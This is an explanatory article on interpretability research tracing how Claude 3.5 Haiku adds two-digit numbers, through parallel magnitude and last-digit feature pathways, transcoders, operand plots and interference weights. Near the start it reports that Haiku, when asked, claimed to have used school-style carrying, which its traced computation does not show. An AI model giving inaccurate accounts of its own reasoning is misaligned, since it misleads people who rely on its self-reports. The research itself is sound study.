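# How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers: a rough estimate and an exact last digit computed in parallel

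## Background: what an attribution graph is and how to read one for a sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "36+59=" with 95. Researchers at Anthropic traced the computation behind that answer and found two calculations happening in parallel. One estimates the sum, the other works out its last digit exactly, and the two results combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones and carried the 1, the method children learn at school.

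The finding comes from two papers that Anthropic published on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and works through the addition example in detail. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Haiku on many other tasks, returns to addition, and reports the explanation Haiku gave when asked. Anthropic also published a plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the same day. Most of the worked examples in *Circuit Tracing* use a smaller research model with 18 layers, but the addition example uses Haiku because the patterns were clearer there. The smaller model has similar but less precise addition machinery.

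### One pass through a transformer

Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or single characters) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. This computation is called a forward pass, and the model runs one for each token it writes.

These models represent a short number as a single token; Ameisen and colleagues plot their results over output tokens from 0 to 999. The model therefore outputs both digits of 95 at once, whereas a person working on paper would write the 5 first and then work out the 9. The model has to compute both digits in the single forward pass that ends at the "=" sign.

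Each token position has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for that token, and every layer adds its output to the stream. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within one position. They consist of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For "36+59=", attention has to bring information about 36 and 59 to the "=" position, where the MLP layers can combine it into information about the sum.

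Interpretability researchers, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, had mostly given up on explaining language models one neuron at a time, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. Individual neurons now look more useful than researchers had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as those of sparse autoencoders, a common kind of trained substitute, and introduced a method for tracing circuits on the neurons themselves. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had already expected graphs made from raw neurons to be useful, but trained substitutes did clearly better in their comparisons, and their account of addition uses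 those.

### The replacement model

The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLP layers. Its units are called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a meaning a person can put into words, such as "the sum ends in 5".

Each feature belongs to a layer and takes its input from the residual stream there. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

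a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

where W_enc is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. A feature can then contribute to the imitated MLP output of its own layer and of every later one, with separate weights for each:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

The transcoder's training loss has two terms. One penalises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over layers. The other penalises feature activity, so that the transcoder uses few features at a time. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, of which an average of 235 are active at each token.

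Letting a feature write to many layers keeps the diagrams short. Models often repeat or amplify the same information over many layers, and a transcoder trained on each layer separately needs a new feature every time. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them all into features at the first layer. However, the substitute no longer has the same causal layout as the original. If the repetition mattered to the original model's computation, the cross-layer diagram hides it.

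Replacing the MLP neurons with the features gives the replacement model. This model only roughly copies the original, and its errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers make a corrected version for each prompt they study, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors that keep its numbers in range. Then, at every layer and position, they add a fixed correction for the transcoder's error. These corrections appear in the diagrams as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

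With the corrections in place, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. It is built to do so, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a tangent used to approximate a curve, which matches the curve at one point and moves away from it elsewhere.

Copying the attention patterns lets researchers follow one feature's effect on another through the attention layers, but it ignores why attention has those patterns, as a later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains. For a sum, the graph can show that the "ends in 9" information moved from the 59 to the "=" sign, but not why the "=" position attended to the 59.

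### Nodes, edges and supernodes

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* lists four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the features active at each position, the error nodes, and the candidate outputs. The researchers include just enough candidate outputs to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

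An edge from node s to node t measures how much s directly contributed to t on this prompt. For a feature it is the product of two numbers,

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s was and w(s→t) is the weight connecting them, added up over all the direct routes from one to the other, including those through attention. Because the attention patterns and scaling factors are fixed, these contributions simply add up. Take some made-up numbers. If a feature for "add a number ending in 9" has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to some later feature, its edge is 2. If that later feature also gets 1.5 from a feature for the other operand and −0.5 from an error node, its total input is 3, and it is active provided 3 is above its threshold. So a graph accounts for each active feature completely, as a sum of things that happened earlier, even if some of those things are uninterpretable errors.

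A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is to prune it. The algorithm ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. It then scores every node by its influence on the output over all paths, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total over paths of every length is

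B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

With the default settings, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This cuts the number of nodes roughly 10-fold and the number of edges roughly 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to balance completeness and legibility. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is a lot to take in.

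Researchers do the remaining steps by hand. They label a feature by looking at passages of text on which it is active and at the output tokens it promotes. One Haiku feature in the addition graph responds to tokens that end in the digit 6, and also to "six" and to "June", the sixth month. The researchers label it _6, where the underscore stands for any digit. A tilde means "approximately", so ~30 means a number near 30. They then group features that seem to play the same role on the prompt into a supernode, which they draw as one box. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. Anthropic estimated that the manual work takes a few hours per graph, for prompts of only tens of words.

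Researchers could easily see what they hope to see here. As one safeguard, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the effect of changing anything. They also treat every graph as a hypothesis about Haiku, since it directly describes only the substitute model. They test the hypothesis by intervening on the original model, suppressing or boosting a group of features and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

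### Ten thousand sums and the operand plot

Unlike nearly every other task in the two papers, adding numbers below 100 can be tested on every possible input. The researchers ran the prompt "calc: a+b=" for every pair of whole numbers a and b from 0 to 99, a total of 10,000 prompts. They included the prefix "calc:" because the 18-layer model does much better with it. Haiku does not need the prefix, but Ameisen and colleagues kept it so that they could compare the two models directly.

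For each prompt, they recorded which features were active at the "=" token, where most of the computation takes place. They then drew an operand plot for each feature, a 100 by 100 grid with a on one axis and b on the other, in which the shade of each square shows how active the feature is on that sum. The plot fully describes the feature's activity as a function of a and b within this range of sums.

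A feature that depends only on b has the same value along any line of constant b, so its plot consists of stripes. A feature that depends only on the total has the same value for 36+59, 37+58 and 38+57, which lie on a diagonal. A feature that requires one condition on a and another on b is active where two sets of stripes cross. These crossings form a grid of dots ten squares apart if the conditions concern last digits, or a single smudge if they concern approximate size.

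*Circuit Tracing* sorts the features at the "=" sign by these shapes, and the main kinds all turn up in the graph for 36+59.

| Kind of feature | What it responds to | Operand plot | Examples for 36+59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add function feature | A property of one operand | Horizontal or vertical stripes | add _9; add ~57 |
| Lookup-table feature | A property of each operand, both required | Grid of dots, or one smudge | _6 + _9; ~36 + ~60 |
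| Sum feature | A property of the total | Diagonal lines or bands | sum = _5; sum ~92 |

Two other groups of features barely appear in the simplified drawings. Some features are active on most of the 10,000 prompts and seem to indicate little more than that the prompt is a calculation. Others have odd, mixed patterns that are hard to describe, and they have less influence on the output.

The drawing for 36+59 has the prompt at the bottom and the answer at the top. Input features for each number sit just above the 36 and the 59, and pick out the number's last digit, its rough size and the number itself. Each arrow stands for a direct contribution, of the kind calculated above, from one group of features to another. Arrows run from the input features to the add function and lookup-table features at the "=" sign, then to the sum features, and then to 95. One path runs from the 59 through _9,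 add _9, _6 + _9 and sum = _5 to 95.

At first the researchers worked only from examples of text, without the plots, and mistook the _6 + _9 feature for a sum = _5 feature. This was an easy mistake because text that adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 tends to continue with a number ending in 5. The two look quite different on the grid. Treated as a simple on-off condition, "the sum ends in 5" covers 1,000 of the 10,000 squares, in 20 diagonal lines. "One number ends in 6 and the other in 9" covers only 200 of those squares and leaves out every sum of a number ending in 7 and one ending in 8, among others. Ameisen and colleagues concluded that if they could mislabel features in arithmetic, where they could check every case, labels in vaguer domains must be a good deal worse.

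### Column addition on the same sum

Anthropic mentions that a model trained on text might have learned to add by memorising a huge table of sums or by picking up the method taught in school. Both would produce recognisable patterns in operand plots. A feature that stored only 36+59=95 would be active in one square, or in two if it ignored the order of the operands.

The school method goes column by column from the right. The ones digits of 36 and 59 are 6 and 9, and 6+9=15, so one writes down 5 and carries 1. In the tens column, 3+5=8, and the carried 1 makes it 9. The answer is 95. In general, if the numbers have tens digits p and q and ones digits u and v, then

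- the carry c is 1 if u+v is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise;
- the last digit of the answer is u+v−10c;
- the remaining part, in tens, is p+q+c.

Every step in this procedure is exact, and the size of the answer plays no part until the end. The steps also have a fixed order, because the tens column can't be completed until the carry is known. Anyone who forgets the carry gets 85 for this sum. Carries are common, since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits produce one, and so do 4,500 of the 10,000 prompts.

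A feature that represented only the carry would be active on exactly those 4,500 sums. In each ten-by-ten block of the operand plot, it would be active on the 45 squares where the last digits add up to 10 or more. Those squares form a small triangle with a stepped edge, and the same triangle would appear in all 100 blocks.

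## How the model estimates the size of the sum

In Haiku's graph for 36+59, features for the size of the two numbers appear at the very start, whereas column addition gives the size of the answer last. The model then builds up an estimate of the total while a separate chain of features computes the last digit.

### The layout of the graph

For 36, the input features are _6 for the last digit, ~30 for the rough size and 36 for the exact value. For 59, they are _9, ~59 and 59. Ameisen and colleagues trace three paths, which they call low-precision, moderate-precision and final-digit, from these features to the answer. The table below sorts the main boxes in their diagram by stage and the information they carry.

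| Stage | Rough size | Last digit | Whole number or last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input features, on 36 and 59 | ~30; ~59 | _6; _9 | 36; 59 |
| Add function features, on "=" | add ~57 | add _9 | – |
| Lookup-table features, on "=" | ~40 + ~50; ~36 + ~60 | _6 + _9 | – |
| Sum features, on "=" | sum ~92 | sum = _5 | sum = _95 |

Two of the three paths carry information about size. The low-precision path goes through the broad lookup-table feature ~40 + ~50, and the moderate-precision path goes through the narrower ~36 + ~60. Both contribute to the estimate "sum ~92". Together, that estimate and "sum = _5" then promote "sum = _95" and the answer 95.

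The usual description of two pathways, one for size and one for the last digit, is a simplification that merges two size paths. Merging them is reasonable because they do the same job at different resolutions, and the boundary between them is loose. Lindsey and colleagues call the chain through the ~36 + ~60 lookup-table feature low-precision, while Ameisen and colleagues describe the feature itself as medium-precision. The term "magnitude pathway" covers both size paths.

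### From "near 57" to "near 92"

The chain through ~36 + ~60 is the easiest to follow. Attention brings information about the 59 to the "=" position, where the "add ~57" feature becomes active.

The next feature, ~36 + ~60, requires one number near 36 and another near 60. "Add ~57" supplies evidence of the number near 60. The drawing has no "add ~36" box, but lookup-table features also take input directly from the operands through attention, so the information about the 36 can arrive that way.

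The third feature, "sum ~92", responds to the total. It is active for 36+59 and also for 45+47, where neither number is near 36 or 60. The model needs the lookup step in between because a single unit of this kind can't detect a total directly from two numbers. This restriction matters even more for the last digit.

The features also affect the answer directly. Ameisen and colleagues drew an output weight plot for each feature, showing how strongly it raises or lowers the logit of each possible number. Low-precision features raise the logits of numbers in the range that their operands imply. So the "~36 + ~60" feature raises the logits of numbers near the correct sum directly, as well as through the "sum ~92" feature. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

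### Why the numbers in the labels do not add up

The feature labels are inconsistent if read as exact arithmetic. The prompt contains 59, but the feature is labeled "add ~57". The lookup-table feature pairs 36 with 60, which add up to 96, but it feeds a feature for totals near 92.

Each label gives roughly the centre of the range over which its feature is active. 59 falls within the range of "add ~57" and also within the "near 60" half of the lookup-table feature. Similarly, 36 is close enough to 30 to activate ~30, and 95 is close enough to 92 to activate "sum ~92". The model does not add the numbers in the labels, so they only need to be near the true values and don't need to agree with each other.

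The connections between features on other sums help to explain the 60. For this, *Circuit Tracing* uses virtual weights, which measure how strongly one feature feeds another through the residual stream alone, without attention. If feature s is in an earlier layer than feature t, the virtual weight is

V(s→t) = (sum of the output weights of s for the layers before t) · (input weights of t)

where the dot is the inner product of two lists of numbers. The weight is the same on every prompt. One difficulty is that all features share the residual stream, so pairs that are never active together can still have large virtual weights that make no difference to anything. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the remaining connections made sense.

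On this wider map, ~36 + ~60 receives input from both "add ~57" and "add ~62". Because the two centres lie on either side of 60, a feature that takes input from both would cover numbers around 60, whichever of the two is more active on a given sum.

The labels deserve some caution. When Ameisen and colleagues worked only from examples of text, they struggled to distinguish low-precision features of different scales, and to tell whether a feature responded to a limited set of numbers or only seemed to because those numbers were common in the text. Operand plots largely solve these problems for sums below 100, but a label such as ~57 is still a summary of a whole range.

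### How the researchers classify addition features

Ameisen and colleagues classify these features partly by their role in the computation, such as add function, lookup table or sum. An add function feature can respond when one particular operand meets its condition, or when either operand does.

The other axis is the kind of condition that the feature responds to. *Circuit Tracing* describes three properties:

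- **Precision.** Some conditions are exact to the ones digit, such as "sum = _5". Others are ranges with definite ends, for example 2 or 10 numbers wide, or fuzzy ranges anywhere from 2 to 50 wide.
- **Modularity.** Some features respond to the value itself, and others to its remainder after division by some number. Remainders after division by 10 and 100 are common, while 2, 5, 25 and 50 are rarer.
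- **Pattern.** A few features respond to how a number is written, such as "starts with 51".

Role and condition are largely independent. "Add _9" and "add ~57" have the same role but different conditions, while "add ~57" and "sum ~92" have different roles but both have fuzzy conditions. "Sum = _95" depends on the remainder after dividing the sum by 100, so it covers both 95 and 195. Both totals occur on the grid, where the largest sum is 99+99=198.

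Pattern features depend on a number's written digits rather than its size. For example, one feature in Haiku promotes numbers that start with 9, such as 9, 95 and 950, which differ greatly in size. Another promotes "simple" numbers, including small ones, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. Pattern features have little influence in the addition graphs.

A model can also represent the size of a sum as a range with exact boundaries instead of fuzzy ones. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, Arora and colleagues found neurons that track the tens digit of the sum. A condition such as "the tens digit is 9" includes every total from 90 to 99 but excludes 89 and 100.

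### What a low-precision feature looks like

On an operand plot, a low-precision feature looks like a blurred version of an exact one. The "add ~57" feature is a wide stripe, while a feature for exactly 57 would be a thin line. The "~36 + ~60" feature is a smudge, and the "sum ~92" feature is a thick diagonal band.

Some made-up ranges show how the smudge differs from the band. Suppose the ~36 + ~60 feature is active when the first number is from 31 to 41 and the second is from 55 to 65. Its smudge then covers 11 × 11 = 121 squares. The totals in the smudge range from 31 + 55 = 86 to 41 + 65 = 106, so the feature narrows each operand to 11 possible values but the sum only to 21.

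If "sum ~92" is active for totals from 85 to 99, its band covers 1,395 squares and runs across the grid from 0+92 to 92+0. A single lookup-table feature covers only a small part of that band, so the sum feature needs input from many of them along the diagonal to respond to the total wherever it occurs. The map of virtual weights includes one called ~58 + ~37, which is nearly the mirror image of ~36 + ~60.

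### How broad features can give a narrow estimate

Several bands, each 15 or 20 numbers wide but with different centres, can together locate a total such as 95 much more precisely than any one of them can. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Haiku.

For example, three sum features could each be active over a range of 17 totals and add 1 to the logit of every number in that range. If the true sum is 95 and all three ranges include it, all three features are active.

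| Feature | Range | Possible totals if only this feature is known |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 to 96 | 17 |
| B | 88 to 104 | 17 |
| C | 93 to 109 | 17 |

Only the numbers from 93 to 96 lie in all three ranges, so they get 3 points each, while every other number gets 2 or fewer. Together, three features, each 17 wide, have narrowed the answer to four candidates, of which only 95 ends in 5.

Real features also vary in how active they are, which can make the estimate finer still. Suppose one feature peaks at 90 and another at 100, and the activity of each falls steadily from 1 at its peak to 0 at a distance of 20:

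activity = 1 − (distance from the peak) / 20

At a total of 95, both features have activity 0.75. Either feature alone would leave two possible totals, because the first also has activity 0.75 at 85 and the second at 105. Only 95 gives 0.75 for both. At 94 the activities are 0.80 and 0.70, so a change of 1 in the total changes their relative activity. Exact readings of both features would therefore identify the total, even though each spans almost 40 numbers. In a real model, noise and interference from other features would limit this precision.

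Haiku's addition graph contains features that could produce this kind of estimate. Its low-precision lookup-table features vary in width, as do its moderate-precision sum features, and a single box in the graph can contain several features. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't establish how precisely the features determine the sum in practice.

A different task provides a clearer example. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) identified features in Haiku that are most active at particular character positions in a line of text, and that together let the model predict line breaks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) re-examined these features and found that most of them closely match individual neurons, so the substitute network probably did not introduce the pattern. Haiku seems to use sets of features with different peaks to track a quantity, at least when it counts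 characters.

### The same machinery in a smaller model

The 18-layer research model, whose addition features are similar to Haiku's but less precise, also makes more mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues report that its most probable output is correct on 98.6% of the addition prompts, compared with 100% for Haiku. The research model therefore gets about 140 of 10,000 sums wrong.

The smaller model has similar features, though it had only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. This way of adding therefore doesn't seem to depend on the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The drawing for 36+59 has fewer than twenty boxes, but the researchers' interactive map of the 18-layer model includes 2,931 features that are prominent on these sums.

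The reconstruction errors give little reason to think that the blurred features come from a poor transcoder rather than from the model itself. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has a normalised error of about 11.5%, against 21.7% for Haiku's, so by this measure the smaller model's transcoder is more accurate.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the imprecision may account for the lower accuracy, but the two models differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't show whether it does. If blurred size features were responsible, many of the wrong answers should have the correct last digit and be off by 10, such as 85 or 105 rather than 95. Errors of 1 or 2 would suggest a problem in the last-digit pathway instead.

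## How the model finds the exact last digit

The last-digit pathway does not depend on how large the numbers are. For 36+59, the model has to produce a last digit of 5 from the 6 and the 9, and the same features would do this for 86+19.

### From "ends in 9" to "ends in 5"

The chain begins on the 59, where a feature for numbers ending in 9 is active. Attention carries this information to the "=" sign, where the "add _9" feature becomes active. It is called an "add" feature because features of this kind represent an addition with one of the two numbers still missing. For example, *Circuit Tracing* describes an "add 9" feature that makes the model output a number nine greater than another number in the text.

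"Add _9" alone does not determine the last digit of the answer. It is active for both 36+59, which ends in 5, and 34+59, which ends in 3.

The next feature, _6 + _9, needs both digits. It gets evidence of the 9 from "add _9", and it can get evidence of the 6 from the 36 through attention. When active, it promotes "sum = _5".

Lindsey and colleagues call this lookup step key because it translates a property of the inputs into a property of the output. The features before it each represent one number in the question, while "sum = _5" represents the answer. The link between _6 + _9 and "sum = _5" is a learned weight. Nothing in the graph suggests that the model counts up from 6 or works out 6 + 9 each time.

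### What the model has memorised

A lookup-table feature is active when the first operand meets one condition and the second operand meets another:

active on a+b if condition₁(a) AND condition₂(b)

Haiku's feature for _6 + _9 is active when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. The order doesn't matter, so it is active on both 36+59 and 59+36.

Several other kinds of feature could also be active on 36+59, so it takes a few other sums to tell them apart. The last column of the table shows how many sums on the 100-by-100 grid fit each description, assuming that "add _9" concerns only the second number.

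| Feature | 36+59 = 95 | 26+49 = 75 | 37+58 = 95 | 34+59 = 93 | Sums on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer to 36+59 | active | – | – | – | 1 or 2 |
| Lookup-table feature: _6 + _9 | active | active | – | – | 200 |
| Operand feature: add _9 | active | active | – | active | 1,000 |
| Sum feature: sum = _5 | active | active | active | – | 1,000 |

The lookup-table feature "_6 + _9" helps with both 36+59 and 26+49, whereas a memorised answer to 36+59 would be useless for 26+49. The feature is also more specific than the ones before and after it in the chain, since "add _9" doesn't distinguish 36+59 from 34+59, and "sum = _5" doesn't distinguish 36+59 from 37+58.

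Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model, like many people, has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. That table has 100 cells, or 55 if the order of the numbers doesn't matter. Memorising every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would take 10,000 answers, or 5,050 if order doesn't matter. Ten of the 100 cells give a last digit of 5: 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 6+9, 7+8 and their reverses. The last-digit pathway uses only the 5 in 6+9=15.

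The published diagrams label only some of the cells, including _4 + _1, _8 + _7 and _9 + _2. But Haiku gets all 10,000 sums right, so it must handle the others somehow.

The evidence that Haiku has not memorised whole two-digit sums is less complete. The drawing for 36+59 contains no feature for that pair of numbers. However, the researchers' wider map of addition features doesn't show whether Haiku has memorised other sums, because its cutoff of 10 prompts would exclude a feature for a single sum. Haiku could have memorised some common sums, such as 50+50, and still use the lookup tables for most of the grid.

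### Why the operands can't activate a sum feature directly

Ameisen and colleagues give a short proof that "sum = _5" can't take its input straight from the two numbers, so the lookup step is necessary.

A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total is above a threshold. Let f be that total, before the nonlinearity. Suppose that all the input comes from the two operands and that each operand makes its own separate contribution. Then, for the prompt x+y,

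f(x+y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

where u(x) is the contribution of the first operand, v(y) is the contribution of the second, and c is a constant. Inside the brackets, x+y stands for the prompt and not for its total, so f(1+4) and f(2+3) can differ. A function of this form is affine in the two operands' contributions. The contributions themselves can be any numbers, and u(36) need not be larger than u(35).

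Now take a second prompt, z+w, and swap the second operands of the two prompts:

f(x+y) + f(z+w) = u(x) + v(y) + u(z) + v(w) + 2c = f(x+w) + f(z+y)

The swap only rearranges the same five pieces, so the total stays the same. If the feature is active on x+y and on z+w, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so their sum is more than twice the threshold. The two terms on the right have the same sum, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold. A feature that is active on x+y and z+w must therefore be active on x+w or z+y. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

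Their example is a feature for "the sum is 5", which should be active on 1+4 and 2+3. Swapping the second operands gives 1+3 and 2+4, which total 4 and 6, so the feature should be inactive on both. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 2 and f is 3 for both 1+4 and 2+3. Then f(1+3) and f(2+4) must add up to 6, so they can't both be below 2. If training pushed f(1+3) down to −10, f(2+4) would be 16.

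The same thing happens with last digits. If a feature took its input directly from the operands and was active on both 36+59 and 37+58, it would also have to be active on 36+58, which is 94, or on 37+59, which is 96.

On an operand plot, the four prompts are the corners of a rectangle. The constraint means a feature can't be active at two opposite corners and inactive at the other two. A sum feature needs that pattern because its plot consists of diagonal lines, and a diagonal line passes through two opposite corners of a small square and misses the other two.

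A lookup-table feature avoids this problem, at least if it accepts the numbers in only one order. Swapping the second operands of 36+59 and 26+49 gives 36+49 and 26+59, where the first number still ends in 6 and the second in 9. A single unit can detect this combination by counting 1 point for each condition, with a threshold of 1.5. "Sum = _5" can then take input from all ten cells that give a 5 and become active if any one of them is. The constraint no longer applies to it, because the lookup-table features have already applied a nonlinearity to the operands' contributions.

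The version of _6 + _9 that accepts either order needs an extra earlier step. If its input came directly from the operands, a feature active on both 36+59 and 59+36 would also have to be active on 36+36 or 59+59. The "add _9" feature may provide that step, since some add function features are active when either operand meets their condition.

### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on the affine form, which Ameisen and colleagues assume. In this form, each operand contributes separately and the contributions add up. Attention could break this, because the local replacement model fixes attention only within one prompt, while the proof compares four prompts. If the "=" position attends more strongly to the 36 when the other number is 59 than when it is 58, the contribution of the 36 depends on both numbers, and the two sides of the equation need not match. The rescaling that keeps the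 numbers in the residual stream within range can cause a similar problem. The constraint therefore holds exactly for a simplified transformer, and for Haiku only to the extent that attention and rescaling stay about the same from one sum to the next.

Even where the assumption holds, the proof establishes only that the model needs some intermediate step. It does not follow that the step has to be a lookup table. For example, a single unit can detect that the last digits of the operands add up to at least 5, because "at least" conditions satisfy the constraint. Four such units, each with output 1 when active and 0 otherwise, would be enough to recognise a last digit of 5:

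(at least 5) − (at least 6) + (at least 15) − (at least 16)

This equals 1 if the two digits add up to 5 or 15, and 0 otherwise. Four units would thus replace ten cells of the table. The evidence that Haiku uses lookup tables comes from the features the researchers found, and it is unclear how much the transcoder's design, which is subject to the same constraint, helped to produce them.

### Connections that are the same on every sum

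The researchers used virtual weights, which stay the same across prompts, to check whether _6 + _9 has the same role in other sums.

A virtual weight covers only a feature's direct influence on a later feature through the residual stream, not its influence through attention or other features. Multiplying the weight by the earlier feature's activation gives the direct contribution on a particular prompt. *Circuit Insights* (2025) attributes this separation of a fixed weight from an input-dependent activation to a 2024 paper on transcoders by Dunefsky and colleagues.

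Leaving out attention matters less for addition than for many tasks. The add function, lookup-table and sum features are all active at the "=" sign, so they can influence one another without attention. But the map omits the links from the 36 and the 59 to the "=" sign.

The connections in Haiku fit the one-digit addition table well:

- "Add _9" feeds many lookup-table features that involve a 9, including _0 + _9 and _9 + _9.
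- _6 + _9 feeds "sum = _5", but also "sum = _15", "sum = _25" and others like them. Ameisen and colleagues think these probably become active when features for the size of the sum support them too.
- "Sum = _5" takes input from several cells of the table, such as _4 + _1 and _8 + _7.

The many links into "sum = _5" are expected given the parallelogram constraint. If no single unit can recognise every sum ending in 5 directly from the operands, a general feature for those sums has to take its input from several more specific features.

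_6 + _9 also affects the answer without going through "sum = _5". Ameisen and colleagues found that it directly raises the logits of numbers ending in 5, and that suppressing it in Haiku spreads the prediction over several neighbouring numbers. This effect supports both 85 and 95, so it helps with the last digit but doesn't determine the whole answer.

### Interference between features

Large virtual weights between features that are never active together usually make maps like this much harder to read. Researchers use the term "interference" for weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

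*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains where interference weights come from. A model has far more features than its residual stream has numbers, so the features' directions have to overlap. If the stream had only two numbers, two features could have directions at right angles to each other, but a third would have to overlap with at least one of them. A virtual weight is an inner product of directions like these, so the overlap produces a weight between unrelated features.

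In one experiment, a small network had to pass 100 features through a list of only 20 numbers and then recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, but the trained network also had many connections between different features. The researchers then trained a second copy from a different random starting point. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

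In a more realistic version of the experiment, useful weights and interference weights had similar sizes, so dropping the small weights would not remove only the interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a real but very small language model with one layer. The model's largest direct weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions" as the next token. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, that weight could only make the predictions worse. However, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were sensible and useful, so size is not always a bad guide.

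Addition features have interference too. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 addition features from the 18-layer model, computed their weights to and from all other features, and checked about 150 million tokens of text for pairs that were active together. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in this text. Some of those pairs might be active together in other text, so this evidence is only suggestive.

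One remedy is to adjust each weight according to how features behave on real text. If V(s→t) is the virtual weight from feature s to feature t, and a(s) and a(t) are their activations, the adjusted weight is

V(s→t) × average of [a(s) · a(t)] / average of a(t)

where the averages run over a large sample of text. Pairs that are never active together get a weight of zero. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this moved many unrelated connections down the list and left mostly others to do with games. However, some extremely small virtual weights became strong after the adjustment, so the ranking depends heavily on the text sample, a limitation that *Circuit Insights* also stresses. The adjustment handles inhibition badly as well. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together and the connection between them disappears.

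The full transcoder has 10 million features, which form about 50 trillion possible pairs. The simpler remedy for addition is to keep only the features that are active on sums. On the map of the 18-layer model, this leaves 2,931 features and about 4.3 million possible pairs.

Keeping only addition features also helps because every remaining feature has an operand plot, which researchers can use to check whether a connection makes sense. The _6 + _9 feature is active only on sums that end in 5, so a positive weight to "sum = _5" is reasonable. A strong positive weight from _0 + _9 to "sum = _5" would look like interference, because no sum fits both descriptions. The restriction does not remove such a pair, since both features are active on many sums, but the plots make it easy to spot.

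Other tasks can rarely be checked this completely, and removing interference may not be enough to make their connections readable. Turner and colleagues estimated that about half of the virtual weights in their one-layer model were helpful on average. Even in a model that small, removing the interference would leave tens of millions of weights to interpret.

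## How the two results fix one answer, and where the carry goes

Late in the forward pass, Haiku has active features for totals near 92 and for totals ending in 5. Neither kind specifies 95 by itself, and none of the features described so far acts as the carried 1 that a person would add to get the 9.

### Adding up the scores

The "sum ~92" feature raises the logits of numbers around 92, and the "sum = _5" feature raises the logits of 5, 15, 25 and so on. These contributions add up, so the model answers with the number that has the highest total. Ameisen and colleagues call this constructive interference, after the way waves reinforce each other where their peaks coincide.

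The late feature "sum = _95" then raises the score of 95, the candidate that the already active features all support. It takes its input from those features, so it adds no new information about the two numbers. It also supports 195, but even a very rough estimate of the sum rules that out.

The scores below are made up to illustrate the process. A number gets 8 points for being 92, and one point fewer for each step away from 92, down to 0. It gets 6 points for ending in 5 and another 3 for ending in 95.

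| Candidate | Near 92 | Ends in 5 | Ends in 95 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 92 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 94 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 95 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 105 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 195 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The model answers 95 because that number fits both results reasonably well. The rough estimate alone would favor 92 and 94 over 95, and the last digit alone would favor 95 no more than 85, 105 or any other number ending in 5.

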